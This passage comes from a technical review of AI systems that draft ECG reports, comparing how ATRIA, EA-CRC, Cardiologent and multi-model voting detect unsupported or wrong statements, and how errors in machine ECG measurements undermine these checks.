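*ATRIA*, from the South Korean company MedicalAI, allows much fuller reports. An analysis agent first runs the company's ECG models, measures the signal and applies diagnostic rules. A manifest holds all these results, with a separate place for laboratory values. A report agent then writes the report from the manifest, and the system records which results each section used.

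A review agent then compares the draft with the stored results. It looks for findings the draft left out, statements that don't match the cited evidence, and statements with no evidence. Its comments go to the report agent for revision and to the clinician, who can ask for more changes. If new information arrives, the system rewrites only the affected sections.

In the published example, the reviewer flagged three statements. One recommended repeated high-sensitivity troponin tests at set intervals and cited European and American guidelines. The manifest contained no troponin result and no guideline text. The advice may be sound for someone with chest pain, but nothing in this patient's data supports it. Another warned that voltage criteria miss many cases of hypertrophy, which is true but was also not in the manifest.

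The third flag shows a weakness in the reviewer. The draft called a QTc of 444 ms borderline and gave limits of 450 ms for men and 460 ms for women. The reviewer accepted the 444 ms value and flagged only the lack of a source for the limits. It did not flag that 444 ms is below both limits. A simple numerical rule would have caught this.

Two further demonstrations add outside information. In the first, the user supplies laboratory results, including a slightly raised troponin, and ATRIA changes its conclusion to say that recent heart muscle injury cannot be excluded. In the second, the user asks for evidence of a slow heart rhythm, and ATRIA retrieves three reference passages. It then attaches a statement to the finding that describes the patient's P waves as normal and the PR intervals as stable. These details may not come from this patient's ECG, because both also appear in the passages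 and the example does not show whether the manifest contained them.

The evaluation consists of four demonstrations like these. It includes no count of unsupported statements before and after revision, and no measure of how often the reviewer flags supported ones. The troponin example shows the flags but not the corrected report. Every language component also uses GPT-5-mini, so the writer and the reviewer may make the same mistakes.

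*EchoMERIT* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound, compared a language-model verifier with a fixed-rule one, using the same small model. On one group of 32 questions, the model got 29 right without a verifier, 29 with the language-model verifier and 32 with the fixed rules. Over all 242 questions, the two verifiers did not differ significantly.

The next table shows both designs applied to the 58-year-old's case, assuming that his EA-CRC list contains only AV block, ATRIA's manifest contains his measurements, and ATRIA's reviewer works as intended.

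| Sentence | Correct? | EA-CRC | ATRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The PR interval is 224 ms." | Yes | Rejected as a measurement | Kept |
| "He has third-degree AV block." | No | May pass | Flagged as a contradiction |
| "The P waves are notched in lead II." | Unknown | May pass | Flagged as unsupported |
| "The QTc of 425 ms is prolonged." | No | Rejected as a measurement | Flagged only if the reviewer compares it with the limit |

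### Scoring whether cited features are real

*CARDIOLOGENT* (Oh, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for patients on heart monitors that has a numerical score for this. It comes from a different team than ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark. The system receives one ECG lead and a pulse signal, in windows of about ten seconds. Programs measure features such as heart rate, regularity and QRS width, and language models debate which rhythm the measurements indicate.

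A model judge grades the faithfulness of each explanation from 1 to 4. The top grade requires numbers within about 25% of the measured values and no invented features. The lowest is for invented features or values wrong by a factor of two. This checks the evidence more directly than comparing an explanation with the correct diagnosis does, but the tolerance is wide. If the measured QRS duration is 100 ms, an explanation can give 125 ms, which is above the threshold for bundle branch block, and still get the top grade.

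When asked for a diagnosis with supporting features, Cardiologent averaged 2.72 for faithfulness and GPT-4o averaged 2.55. GPT-4o received only the plots and the raw signal values, so the measurements seem to have given Cardiologent a small advantage at best. Cardiologent's average was below 3, the grade for an explanation with one minor error, so supplying correct numbers evidently did not stop the model from making claims that the judge considered wrong.

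For whole patients, the developers' "faithfulness" scale instead rates whether the cited features fit the named rhythm, such as irregular beats for atrial fibrillation. It does not measure whether those features are in the recording.

### Voting among models

An earlier approach used agreement between models as the check. Huang, Nezafati and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Powered Multiagent Ensemble for Mitigating Hallucination*, had seven open models read written ECG reports, not waveforms, and decide whether the cardiologist had diagnosed atrial fibrillation or the related atrial flutter. The label with the most votes was accepted unless it fell short of a set number of votes, in which case the report went to a person.

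| Votes required | Accuracy on the labelled reports | Reports sent to a person (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 99.0% | 80 |
| 4 of 7 | 98.2% | 1 |
| 3 of 7 or fewer | 98.0% | 0 |

In one case a small model, Gemma 7B, wrote that a report contained the words "possible atrial fibrillation/flutter". The phrase was not in the report but was in the researchers' instructions, so the model probably copied it from there. Two other models also gave a wrong label, and the correct label won with four votes.

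Huang and colleagues argue that different models are very unlikely to invent the same thing, but their results suggest that the models' errors overlap considerably. The seven models were wrong on about 4.7% of the reports on average. If their errors were independent, four or more models would be wrong together on about 0.015% of reports, or fewer than one in 600. With four votes required, the ensemble made about 11 errors and beat its best single member by only about one report.

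Voting would probably work less well on waveforms. In one of Gao and colleagues' cases, four general models all gave the same wrong PR interval, so a vote would have confirmed it.

Disagreement is still a useful warning. In the blind review by Masimov and colleagues, experts checked 100 claims about cardiology guidelines that a verifier had accepted. Of the claims that a second model had disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of those chosen at random. All five errors were small departures from the guidelines, such as a threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

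### When the record is wrong

A report can match its manifest exactly and still be false. *False Negative ECG Device Results May Increase the Risk of Adverse Events* (Dekie and Kleiman, 2022) compared automatic measurements of 261,572 ECGs from cancer trials with measurements by trained technicians and cardiologists. The average QTc differed by only 1.8 ms. But of the 330 ECGs that the specialists found to have a QTc above 500 ms, a level linked to a potentially fatal rhythm, the machines put 184 (55.8%) at or below 500 ms. The machines were more reliable on QRS duration, missing 7.3% of the values above 120 ms.

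In one recording, the machine marked the end of the T wave too early and gave a QTc of 354 ms, while the specialists measured 506 ms. A verifier that relied on the machine would accept "the QTc is normal" and reject the true statement that it is long. Segmentation errors caused the same kind of false rejection in Xu and colleagues' code-writing checker.

The 55.8% figure may be somewhat high. Both researchers work for Clario, a company that measures ECGs for drug trials, and its staff may have overestimated some of the 330 values. Even so, one of the two machine programs in the study was 12SL, which also supplied the measurements for RAG-TRACE's verifier.

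In Cardiologent, a rhythm missed at an early stage affects every later one. Its window-level stage scored an F1 of 0.00 on ventricular tachycardia, a fast and dangerous rhythm that starts in the lower chambers. For the nine patients with this as their main rhythm, Cardiologent's final assessments averaged 8.3 out of 24, compared with 13.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such pipeline. For patients with atrial fibrillation, which Cardiologent usually detects, it averaged 21.4 to Gemini's 14.2. The final critic can't repair the omission, because it removes any finding that the earlier stages don't support, even a correct mention of the tachycardia.

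*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested how a single early error affects general-purpose agents by putting one wrong but validly formatted value into an agent's first tool request. In runs whose tool requests went through and passed validation, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Checking a manifest's format would likewise not reveal a wrong PR interval.

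A second measurement program can catch some of these errors if the system sends disagreements to a person instead of accepting one program's measurements. It won't help when both programs misplace the same wave.

### True findings that the reports leave out

Restricting a report also removes true statements, and neither EA-CRC nor ATRIA measures how many. EA-CRC rejects every measurement, including correct ones. Its 23 labels also omit most rhythm diagnoses, so its lists cannot include atrial fibrillation, the most common serious rhythm disorder, even when the ECG shows it clearly.

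Within those labels, a user can reduce omissions by setting a lower tolerated miss rate, but the clinician then has more extra findings to rule out. Lowering the rate from 10% to 5% lengthens the average list from about three diagnoses to more than four, and roughly seven in ten of those have no matching reference label.

ATRIA loses less information because it can keep measurements and descriptions that match the manifest. Its reviewer still flags true general statements, such as the warning about voltage criteria, but the system can reword them or attach a source. A clinician might reasonably want to keep the troponin advice, separated from the findings under a heading for general guidance. EA-CRC does not have these options. Its report on the 58-year-old could include his AV block but not the PR interval of 224 ms that is the evidence for it.
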